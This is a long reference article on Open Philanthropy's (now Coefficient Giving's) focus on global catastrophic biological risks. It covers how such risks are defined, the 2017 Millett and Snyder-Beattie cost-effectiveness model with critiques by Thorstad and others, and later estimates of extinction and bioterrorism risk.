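# Open Philanthropy's focus on global catastrophic biological risks rather than ordinary pandemics

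## How the program defines catastrophic biological risk and how it came to focus on it

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025, is a philanthropic funder with a program on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Biosecurity means protecting people from dangerous biological agents, whether those arise in nature, escape from a laboratory or serve as weapons. Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the program as managing director. His team gives priority to biological events that might end civilization or permanently damage it, over the outbreaks and pandemics that health agencies routinely handle. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes the team's aim as guarding "against catastrophic biological risks, especially ones from advanced technology".

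Specialists call the danger of such an event a global catastrophic biological risk, or GCBR. They disagree about how bad an event has to be before it counts. The most extreme category is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilization never recovers. An ordinary pandemic, on the scale of 1918 influenza or COVID-19, kills millions or tens of millions of people, but civilization survives. Global health security is the routine public work of finding and stopping outbreaks through surveillance, laboratories, health systems and vaccines.

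The case for starting with the worst events relies on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of eight million deaths, the same as a disaster certain to kill eight million. Counting the people who would then never be born makes the figure for extinction far larger, and Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett built a cost-effectiveness model on that idea in 2017. The weak point is the probability. Researchers can estimate it roughly from history for ordinary pandemics, but they need other methods for events that have never happened.

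The program has this focus because it judges that very large events matter most and that people are more likely than nature to cause them. It reached the first judgment several years before the second.

### How the focus developed

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). By 2014 the partners were exploring "global catastrophic risks", which GiveWell defined as risks that could "change the very long-term trajectory of humanity" for the worse. These ranged from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards, through the end of industrial civilization, to extinction. The definition is hard to apply because whether an event qualifies depends on what happens in the centuries after it, and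 GiveWell (2015) acknowledged that such long-term consequences "are very hard to predict".

The organization put biosecurity on its list because it might include risks of this size. The earliest account of its thinking is Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, the undated write-up of what the staff called a "shallow investigation". They based it mainly on conversations with four specialists between July and October 2013. They guessed that natural pandemics, especially influenza, "likely present the largest current threat", and thought a bioterrorist attack might well do less harm than a major flu pandemic. But they expected the danger from engineered pathogens to grow as the technology spread and required less skill, and they thought it at least conceptually possible that research could produce a pathogen much worse than any that had evolved.

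The staff knew of no systematic estimates of these risks, called their own work "rather cursory", and listed as an open question how far biosecurity threats were a global catastrophic risk. Their ideas for a new funder were fairly conventional: better disease surveillance, broad-spectrum flu vaccines, faster vaccine production, stockpiles, stronger public health institutions, and closer oversight of research that could do harm as well as good. Much of that list falls under global health security. Still, the staff had already distinguished the subject from ordinary global health work because it concerned improbable events with worldwide effects rather than a continuing burden of disease.

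Open Philanthropy then looked for someone to run a program. Its *Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness Senior Program Officer Job Posting* offered the "key founding role" and described the organization's interests as preliminary and open to revision. It hired Jaime Yassif, who came from the U.S. Department of Defense and had also worked on the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries stop outbreaks before they spread. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the nonprofit she joined afterwards, calls her the program's inaugural officer in *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. She was a senior fellow there by 2021. Snyder-Beattie joined the program after five years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to The Org's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. By 2022 he was the program's senior program officer.

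Yassif (2017) set out her understanding of GCBRs in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a two-page commentary in the journal *Health Security*. A machine-written abstract of the commentary, which is less trustworthy than her own words, mentions events that kill more than a hundred million people, and also slower routes to disaster such as widespread harm to fertility. According to the abstract, she thinks pandemics of this size would probably cause further failures in the systems people depend on, and engineered pathogens may be more likely than natural outbreaks to cause a GCBR. Zabel (2017), a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, also described the program's work to outsiders as mitigating GCBRs in a talk titled *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*.

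From then on, the wording moves steadily toward human-made threats. In April 2018, Coefficient Giving's *Research and Development to Decrease Biosecurity Risks from Viral Pathogens* stated that "natural, and to a greater extent engineered, pathogens" could cause global catastrophes. The team now writes on Coefficient Giving's fund page that COVID-19 was "far from a worst-case scenario" and that advances in biotechnology and AI could make future biological risks more severe than natural disease. This change is only partly a reversal, because the 2013 guess concerned the threat at that time and came with a forecast that the balance would shift. A funder whose grants take years to produce results has some reason to act on that forecast, although the staff gave no date or probability for it in 2013.

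### Where the threshold lies

Staff at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the best-known definition of a GCBR in 2017. It covers events in which biological agents, natural or engineered, released on purpose or by accident, could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. The Center adds that such events, if unchecked, would cause great loss of life and sustained damage to governments, economies, societal stability or global security. The definition gives no death toll. The program helped fund this work. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported a $16 million grant to the Center in January 2017, partly for an initiative on catastrophic risks from pandemic pathogens.

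*Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), written after Yassif moved to NTI, defines GCBRs as events that "could cause severe damage to human civilization, potentially jeopardizing its long-term survival". This is close to GiveWell's 2014 definition but excludes the least severe outcomes it covered, such as a long slowdown in living standards.

Other writers define the threshold by number of deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, "loosely define" a global catastrophe as 100 million deaths and reserve existential risk for total extinction. Gregory Lewis, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, uses a much higher threshold in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a profile for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. As a rough indicator, he says an event begins to threaten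 civilization when it kills 10% of humanity, about 800 million people today. He calls this guesswork and says others could reasonably set the threshold higher or lower.

Three examples show how much depends on the choice. *For the Good of the Globe* (Johnson 2024) cites a World Health Organization figure of around 15 million excess deaths worldwide during COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and Coefficient Giving puts the total at tens of millions over five years. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, or 2.5% to 5% of the world's population. For antimicrobial resistance, the spread of microbes that drugs no longer kill, Lewis cites a worst-case model with 100 million deaths over 35 years and a loss of 2% to 3.5% of world output.

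| Definition | COVID-19 | 1918 influenza | Antimicrobial resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security: sudden disaster beyond collective control | Arguable | Arguable, with a stronger case | Outside, if "sudden" is a strict condition |
| Yassif and colleagues: threat to civilization's long-term survival | Outside, as they state | Outside, judging by its aftermath | Outside, on Lewis's reasoning |
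| Millett and Snyder-Beattie: 100 million deaths | Outside | At or below the line | On the line, if deaths over decades count |
| Lewis, for 80,000 Hours: 10% of humanity | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Nearly everything in the Johns Hopkins row depends on how one reads "control". No government or company stopped COVID-19 from spreading round the world, and it did lasting economic damage. But vaccines and public health measures reduced the harm, and one can doubt that it was "extraordinary" in the sense intended. The word "sudden" is also hard to apply. Drug resistance builds up over decades, yet Johnson, a bioethicist who quotes the Center's definition, lists extreme resistance across several pathogens as a possible GCBR. Lewis rules resistance out for a reason unrelated to speed. At worst, it would return humanity to life without antibiotics, which is how people lived for most of the past.

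A fixed number of deaths is easier to apply, but it gives odd results. A pandemic that killed the same share of people today as influenza did in 1918 would kill 200 to 400 million, well above Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold, although the original outbreak barely reached it. However, a modelling study that Lewis cites estimated that the 1918 outbreak would kill tens of millions if it happened now, because modern medicine would save most of those who fell ill. Counting deaths without a time limit also includes familiar diseases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that smallpox killed perhaps 500 million people in the twentieth century, but nobody treats that as a single catastrophe.

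Lewis's percentage better fits the idea of a threat to the whole species, but it can miss the destruction of particular societies. For example, epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas helped reduce the native population of Mexico by about 80% in the sixteenth century. The losses crippled the civilizations there but had a comparatively small effect on the world's population.

The definitions mostly classify COVID-19 the same way, and it is the case that matters most for the contrast with ordinary pandemics. They differ on events that kill between roughly 100 million and 800 million people, a range that would include a pandemic as deadly in proportion as the one in 1918. The GCBR label therefore doesn't determine whether a funder of GCBR work should treat such an event as part of its job.

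### An objection to the category

Megan Palmer and three co-authors at Stanford raised this difficulty in 2017, in the same issue of *Health Security* as Yassif's commentary. *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* pointed out that some scholars consider epidemics the only global catastrophes in the historical record, while others hold that no epidemic has ever qualified. The Johns Hopkins definition did not resolve the matter, since the Center did not classify actual events.

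They then questioned each criterion. They argued that deaths are probably not the best measure of harm, because an agent that disabled people for a long time could harm a society more than one that killed them. Suddenness is not essential either, because several modest outbreaks, or an outbreak combined with a cyberattack, could together cause a catastrophe that none would have caused alone. Panic can also cause damage beyond that of the disease itself.

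Palmer and her colleagues' remarks on control bear most directly on the program's choice. They wrote that the 2009 H1N1 influenza escaped containment because of poor vaccine delivery and other weaknesses in public health systems. That pandemic was mild, so if failure to contain a disease were enough to make it a GCBR, the category would include events that were not catastrophic. The definition therefore relies mostly on the word "extraordinary" to exclude them. And if fragile health systems can turn a manageable outbreak into a catastrophe, then some global health security work is also GCBR work, which counts against treating the two as separate. Palmer and her colleagues still did not want to drop the category. They thought a clearer account of what drives the risks would help people set priorities even without precise thresholds.

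### Why the emphasis falls on human-made threats

In their cost-effectiveness paper and a commentary titled *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued against treating nature as the main source of biological risks that meet a very high threshold. A pathogen that kills its hosts quickly often has less chance to spread, so natural selection tends to work against the deadliest combinations of traits. Some diseases kill almost everyone who goes untreated, and others have reached nearly every community on Earth, but no known disease does both while also resisting treatment. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that nature is unlikely to produce a pathogen with all the worst properties at once. A person who wanted to create one would not be limited in the same way, and advances in biotechnology might make it possible.

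The historical record gives this some support. Lewis notes that disease has rarely driven any species extinct and that modern humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which together make a very high natural risk implausible. No such record exists for engineered pathogens. But natural disease can come close to destroying a population that has no immunity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a rat species on Christmas Island that died out from disease, and Native American peoples who, in the worst cases, lost between 86% and 98% of their numbers when several new diseases arrived together. Humanity's size and spread are part of what protects it as a whole.

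For a catastrophe to happen, someone able to cause one must also want to, or be careless enough to cause it by accident. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for ability. Governments have run large biological weapons programs, and the Soviet one developed agents that were more virulent and more resistant to treatment. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity, but they feared that a state might do so as a deterrent. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought biological weapons with the stated aim of human extinction, but it and similar groups have so far lacked the means. Yassif and colleagues add that causing a global catastrophe would not serve most states' interests, so accidents and attacks that spread further than planned are a serious part of the danger.

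Yassif and her co-authors also expect natural pandemics to become more frequent because of urbanization, globalization and environmental damage, but they judge a human-caused event more likely to reach GCBR scale. Most pandemics could still be natural even if the rare one that mattered most to civilization was caused by people. In her chapter of *The Long View* (Cargill and John, eds., 2021), Yassif urged readers to consider both natural and human-caused pandemics, even though she thought engineered pathogens could pose the greater risk.

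## The cost-effectiveness case: Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 paper

The cost-effectiveness model behind this argument comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote at Oxford, not at Open Philanthropy. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute announced it as one of three biosecurity papers by its researchers in a single issue of *Health Security*. Snyder-Beattie was the institute's Director of Research and had not yet joined Open Philanthropy's program, though Open Philanthropy later recommended a £20,000 gift to Oxford that went partly toward his research costs. So the paper doesn't state the program's policy, but it is the fullest account of how Snyder-Beattie, who now runs the program, has compared the options.

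In their 2017 paper, Millett and Snyder-Beattie respond to skeptics who think extinction from disease is so unlikely that working on it wastes money. They use a cost-effectiveness analysis, which divides what an effort costs by the good it does.

### The formula and its inputs

Millett and Snyder-Beattie measured benefits in life-years. One life-year is one year of one person's life, so saving a child might gain seventy life-years and saving an eighty-year-old fewer than ten.

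Economists usually apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which later costs and benefits count for less. At 5%, a life-year fifty years away has about 9% of the value of one today, and at 1% it has about 61%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used no discount in their main results, because most detailed philosophical work on the subject supports the view that future people matter as much as present ones. They then repeated the calculation with discounting for policymakers who care mainly about the near term.

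The formula is

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost of the effort, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the life-years lost in each event, and R is the fraction of the risk that the spending removes.

To estimate the cost, C, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a World Bank estimate that bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. Only a third of countries reported meeting those standards in 2014. They put the cost of a century of this protection at roughly $250 billion.

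The World Bank expected the improvements to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the same 20% to bioterrorism and biological warfare. They assumed the improvements would cut extinction risk by only 1%, since anyone who built a pathogen to end humanity would probably design it to defeat vaccines and drugs. They called the 1% conservative, but it is only a judgment.

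For L, they counted fifty life-years for each ordinary death. For extinction they included future generations, assuming that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That gives 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, which they rounded to 10^16.

### Guessing the probability of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated N for small attacks from historical records, which suggest about one biological crime or terrorist incident a year. For warfare, they found 18 cases of actual or possible use by states in 85 years, or about 20% a year, and halved that rate because so many of the cases occurred during great-power wars, which are rare. There is no comparable record for extinction, so they tried three methods of estimating the risk.

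The simplest model was an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. The organizers neither corrected for who chose to answer nor tested participants' skill at estimating probabilities. The paper's range for this model, 0.0005 to 0.02 per century, runs from the figure for natural pandemics to the figure for engineered ones, so it doesn't express uncertainty about a single risk.

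The laboratory model began with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific's risk assessment of research on pathogens that could cause pandemics, which put the yearly chance of an accident in the United States starting a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include the rest of the world. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, which gives a yearly chance of 1.6 to 80 in 100 million. They called the one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and the result is proportional to it. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that the Gryphon report modeled no more than 80 million deaths and did not discuss existential risk.

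The last method used a power law, in which each tenfold increase in severity makes an event rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, that factor is about three. Extending the curve gives a 0.0014% chance that any one attack kills more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths lead to extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war, assuming a new war every two years and a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, gives 0.5 in a million.

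This is a very long extrapolation. It also assumes that every attack harms somebody, although only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the paper's data, the 2001 anthrax letters, caused any deaths. Counting only fatal attacks would reduce the terrorism estimate more than tenfold. The probability of extreme events may also fall faster than the extrapolation assumes. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* found that a power law with a cut-off fitted the record of past epidemics well and gave much lower odds for the most extreme ones.

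Millett and Snyder-Beattie accepted that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but they did not find this comforting, because when the best estimate of a risk is tiny, the true risk has more room to be higher than lower. They also noted that the laboratory and power-law models are based on the past, so they leave out technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons, which was their greatest worry. That is a fair reason to call those models conservative about the future, but it doesn't fix their weak steps.

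### Results

With the survey's 2%, the calculation is

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $250 billion / 2 trillion = $0.125

so a life-year costs twelve and a half cents. The table gives the rest of the paper's results, together with a row for ordinary pandemics that is this reference's own calculation.

| Threat | Events per century | Loss per event | Risk removed | Cost per life-year | At 1% discount | At 5% discount |
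|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 1–10 deaths | 20% | $25m–$250m | – | – |
| Event | 10 | 100–1,000 deaths | 20% | $2.5m–$25m | – | – |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 deaths | 20% | $250,000–$2.5m | – | – |
| *Ordinary pandemic (added)* | *3* | *20 million deaths* | *20%* | *$420* | *$530* | *$1,100* |
| Extinction, survey (Model 1) | 0.0005–0.02 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $0.125–$5 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
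| Extinction, laboratory (Model 2) | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 | $190,000–$9.7m | $330,000–$16m |
| Extinction, power law (Model 3) | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $18–$50 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Without discounting, every extinction estimate is at least 100 times cheaper per life-year than preventing small attacks. That is the paper's headline finding.

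At a 5% discount rate, ten billion life-years every year forever are worth about twenty years of them now, so the total falls from 10^16 life-years to 200 billion. The survey model still meets the paper's standard for health spending in rich countries, which generally treats anything under $100,000 per life-year as reasonable. The laboratory and power-law models fail it at both discount rates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conceded that on those models ordinary healthcare is a better use of money. They maintained that, within a biosecurity budget, extreme risks still deserve priority over low-casualty attacks. Their estimates clearly support this for incidents, but less clearly for disasters, whose cost overlaps with the laboratory model's.

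Millett and Snyder-Beattie also stated that reducing existential risk is worthwhile even for people with short horizons if the risk is above 0.0001 a year, or about 1% a century. Their figures support a much lower threshold. At 1% a century, a life-year would cost only $1,500 to $2,600 after discounting. The cost reaches $100,000 when the risk is around 0.0002 per *century*, so the published threshold is either very cautious or in the wrong unit.

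### What the comparison leaves out

Every row of the table gives the cost-effectiveness of improving basic health systems worldwide. This is global health security work, which the program ranks second. On the paper's assumptions, most of the benefits would come from a slightly lower chance of extinction. The table doesn't include specialized work on worst cases, so it can't show that such work would do better.

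Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommended specialized work: contingency plans for extreme pandemics, diagnostics that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, and more staff for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose support unit had three people and cost under $1 million a year. They argued that cheap opportunities probably exist because governments have neglected the worst cases. To be as cost-effective as general health spending, a $1 billion project would need to remove only 0.004% of extinction risk. This may well be achievable, but they didn't estimate how much any of their proposals would reduce the risk. Their first recommendation was to do more research before anyone commits large sums "on the basis of unreliable evidence".

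The paper also omits ordinary pandemics. Its published table goes from disasters that kill at most 100,000 people straight to the end of humanity, because the lower rows come from the history of deliberate attacks. But the World Bank's 20% estimate was about pandemics, so the paper leaves out the one row for which it had a published figure for R.

The added row assumes three pandemics a century with 20 million deaths each. The total of 60 million is close to the combined toll of 1918 influenza and COVID-19, using the WHO figure for COVID-19 that Johnson cites. With fifty years of life lost per death and a 20% reduction, $250 billion saves 600 million life-years at about $420 each. If the victims are mostly old and lose fifteen years each, the cost rises to about $1,400 per life-year.

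Preventing ordinary pandemics therefore looks hundreds of times more cost-effective than the best of the published non-extinction estimates. Without discounting, preventing extinction is still generally cheaper. It costs 80 to 3,300 times less on the survey model and 8 to 23 times less on the power-law model, while the laboratory model ranges from 13 times cheaper to nearly four times more expensive. These margins are much smaller than the paper's hundredfold minimum, and ordinary errors in the inputs could now change the result on the two conservative models.

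Comparing pandemic prevention with the discounted extinction results requires discounting both. If the spending and the pandemics are spread evenly over the century, discounting shrinks them in the same proportion, so it changes the cost per life-year only by reducing the value of later years within each saved life. Fifty years of life count as about 39 at a 1% rate and 18 at 5%, which gives the $530 and $1,100 in the table. Preventing pandemics is then more than a hundred times cheaper than preventing extinction under the laboratory and power-law models. Under the survey's 2% estimate, it is slightly cheaper, or slightly more expensive if each death prevented saves fifteen years of life instead of fifty. So at these discount rates, the case for preventing extinction rather than ordinary pandemics depends on an informal survey from 2008.

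Even without discounting, extinction may not be the only event with permanent effects. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) challenge the assumption that population recovers fully from anything less than extinction. According to a machine-written summary of their 2025 version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, if culture determines family size, a population that loses half its people stays half as large as it would otherwise have been. In that model, a pandemic that killed 0.2% of humanity would remove 0.2% of all future life-years, and the figure in the added row would fall to about two cents. Few people would trust a model of fertility for a million years, and in other standard models the population recovers partly or completely. But the million-year figure in the extinction rows also depends on speculation about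 an equally distant future.

### Whether the future is that long

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, attacks the 10^16 directly. The figure assumes that if biology doesn't end humanity this century, nothing else will for a million years or so. Thorstad instead supposes that humanity faces a total extinction risk *r* in every century, of which *b* is biological. A program that cuts *b* by 1% in the present century then adds

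10^12 × 0.01*b* / *r*

life-years, where 10^12 is the number that ten billion people live in a century. With *b* at 2% and *r* at 20%, the program adds a billion life-years, and each costs $250.

A rough check gives the same answer. At 20% per century, humanity can expect to last about five more centuries. The paper's 10^16 life-years amount to 10,000 centuries, so the expected future is 2,000 times shorter and the cost per life-year is 2,000 times higher, rising from $0.125 to $250. The check also shows that Thorstad copied the survey model's lower probability as 0.005 instead of 0.0005, so the top of the revised range should be about $10,000, not the printed $1,000. The laboratory model now gives $60,000 to $3.1 million and the power-law model $35,000 to $100,000. At a total risk of 1% per century, these ranges fall to $3,000–$150,000 and $1,800–$5,000. Thorstad uses about $100 per life-year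 for the best global health charities, and the estimate in the added pandemic row is also above that.

Thorstad's 20% is close to an estimate from the same 2008 survey that supplied the 2% for engineered pandemics. The survey's median estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 19%, and someone who relies on one of these estimates needs a reason to ignore the other. Thorstad had already argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, since people saved from one catastrophe would soon face another.

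The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. If humanity gets through a dangerous century or two and then becomes much safer, surviving this century could lead to a very long future. The philosopher Toby Ord made a version of this argument in comments under the forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agreed that permanently high risk would reduce the benefit "from 'overwhelming' to just 'large'", but thought it more contentious to assume permanently high risk than to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species. The nautilus has survived for 500 million years, and a 1-in-400 chance that humanity lasts as long would by itself give an expected future of more than a million years.

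The arithmetic in Ord's reply is strong. With a 10% chance that extinction risk soon drops to almost nothing, Thorstad's 2,000-fold penalty becomes roughly tenfold, and the survey model's cost estimate is between $1.25 and $50. But nearly all of the value then comes from an unlikely future, and Ord acknowledged that one might distrust expected-value comparisons in such cases. The disagreement is about whether a small chance of a very long future should determine where money goes today.

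Thorstad also doubts the paper's assumption of ten billion people. Fertility is below replacement in most rich countries, and Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. Thirty billion lives of eighty years each come to 2.4 × 10^12 life-years, about 4,000 times fewer than the paper assumed. Nobody can forecast birth rates over such long periods, but the projection shows that humanity could survive for a long time with a small population.

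### A case that doesn't need future generations

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, avoid the dispute by counting only the deaths that a catastrophe would cause directly. Carl Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford. They object that the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices now for minute reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, in which governments put a price on small reductions in their citizens' risk of death.

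They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the U.S. Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% for ten years. Even the share for Americans already alive, about $510 billion, exceeds the cost.

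The weak input is again the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points mainly by calling it a low bar, and the package's benefits no longer exceed its costs if the reduction is below about 0.06 points. The package also covers three dangers, so their analysis doesn't establish that the biological part alone would be worth its cost.

Passing a government's test also doesn't settle what a philanthropist should fund. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. With the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the cost falls to $16,000 per life. Preventing ordinary pandemics costs about $21,000 per life on the assumptions in the added row, and GiveWell's estimate for the best global health charities is around $5,000.

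## Estimates of how likely the worst events are and what would cause them

The extinction probabilities in the 2017 paper differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and most conclusions about cost depend on which one is right. Researchers have since found a fairly solid limit on the probability of natural extinction, but they still rely mainly on judgment to estimate the probability of the engineered catastrophes that most concern the program.

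### Humanity's survival record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of human history to set an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. If natural causes have the same chance *μ* of ending humanity every year, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so a risk that high is almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is one in ten, so a risk between these two rates is unlikely but possible. Counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three limits come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

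These limits apply to all natural dangers combined, including any that nobody has thought of. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the study, as the acknowledgments in its *Author Correction* show.

Survivorship bias could undermine this calculation, because only a species that has survived can do it, so its long history might just be luck. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the past. In their simplest model, the bias raises the limits by at most a factor of two. If the risk were very high, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so early, and would have short histories. The limits fail only if developing science takes a long and almost fixed time, which the researchers find implausible.

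The method doesn't apply to dangers that early humans never faced, such as biological warfare. It applies only partly to natural disease, since modern travel can spread a new virus further than before. It also gives little information about pandemics short of extinction, because humanity's history would be just as long if a plague had killed a tenth of the population every thousand years.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, combined outbreak records with hundreds of thousands of simulated epidemics. It puts the chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at about 50% over 25 years, or 2.7% a year. The modeling company Metabiota had earlier estimated 2.5% to 3.3% a year, according to Devex's *How might probability inform policy on pandemics*. The Center calls its estimates a lower bound because they include only certain natural pathogens. It expects respiratory epidemics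 to kill 2.5 million people a year on average, mostly in rare, severe events. Because those events cause most of the deaths, there is reason to prepare for severe pandemics rather than frequent small outbreaks, regardless of the risk from engineered pathogens.

### Base rates for attacks and accidents

Researchers can also estimate the risk from how often related events, such as wars and laboratory accidents, have happened. In May 2022 Open Philanthropy offered to fund $500,000 to $2 million of such work. *Request for Proposals* (Binder and Snyder-Beattie, 2022) gave applicants two hypothetical scenarios in which scientists inadvertently publish the outline of an agent that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Creating the agent would take ten PhD-level biologists two years and $10 million in the first scenario, and one biologist two years and $1 million in the second. Applicants were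 to estimate how often per year someone would create and release the agent, deliberately or by accident.

The biology was deliberately left out of the scenarios. Binder and Snyder-Beattie advised against "threat assessment", or investigating the ways someone could cause a catastrophe, because the information it produces is dangerous. They asked instead for databases of terrorist groups and laboratory accidents, forecasts of war between great powers, and estimates of how often states break international taboos. One idea was to ask experts which countries would seek nuclear weapons if a whole program cost only $10 million. Open Philanthropy later published a list of the proposals it funded.

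Even a perfect answer to the scenarios would give only the rate of release once such an agent was obtainable, not the chance that scientific advances will make it obtainable.

The secrecy also makes the program's estimates hard to check. Thorstad complains in *Exaggerating the risks* that he has struggled to get effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, to tell him what the threat is supposed to be. Many of the movement's leading figures give estimates of 1.0% to 3.3% by 2100, which he considers "a bit too high".

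*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy research organization GovAI, estimates the risk that one person or a very small group will start an epidemic with an engineered virus, which is close to the second scenario. Righetti multiplied six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also get past the other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the resulting deaths. He drew the inputs from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

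Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make a virus as complex as influenza today (90% range 23,000 to 405,000). He puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%). He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make such a virus and also helps attackers plan. Without new safeguards, he estimates that this would raise the yearly chance to 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were lower, at 0.1% today and 0.6% in the AI scenario.

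The attacks Righetti modeled would mostly be no larger than an ordinary pandemic. His central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if the pathogen spreads widely, with an upper figure of 10 million. Expected deaths are 2,000 a year at present, 14,000 with the AI assistance, and 50,000 if AI also helps attackers discover new viruses. The Center for Global Development's figure for natural respiratory epidemics is 50 times the highest of these. The program's emphasis on human-made threats therefore depends on the risk of attacks far worse than the ones Righetti modeled.

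### The program's own estimates

Snyder-Beattie gave his estimate of the overall risk in an interview with 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy changed its name. He put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3% within our lifetimes. If a lifetime is 80 years and the yearly risk *p* is constant, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^80 = 0.01 gives *p* ≈ 0.00013

1 − (1 − *p*)^80 = 0.03 gives *p* ≈ 0.0004

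which is just above the 2017 paper's threshold of 0.0001 a year. Later in the interview he used the same 1% to 3% as the chance of extinction, although a catastrophe can threaten human survival without ending it.

He has since explained his reasoning in two posts on the program's blog, Defenses in Depth. Part I covers the kinds of threat and how to respond to them, and Part II covers who might cause a catastrophe. The July issue of GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for biosecurity groups, listed both posts among the team's recent work.

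In Part I, Snyder-Beattie assigns more than 99% of extinction-level biological risk to technology rather than nature. He cites his 2019 paper for a "firm" limit on natural extinction of less than one in a million. This overstates the paper's result, since the limit described there as almost guaranteed is 1 in 14,000 a year. The 99% figure depends on which limit is used. With the paper's tightest limit, 1 in 870,000, natural causes add at most a 0.009% chance of extinction over 80 years, which is less than 1% of his total, as he claims. With the limit of 1 in 87,000, they could add up to 0.09%, or 3% to 9% of his total. Technology still dominates under both limits, provided that his total is about right.

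Part II divides the risk by who would cause it:

| Source | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and other non-state actors | 80% | 65–95% |
| State weapons programs | 15% | 5–25% |
| Accidents by well-intentioned scientists | 5% | 1–10% |

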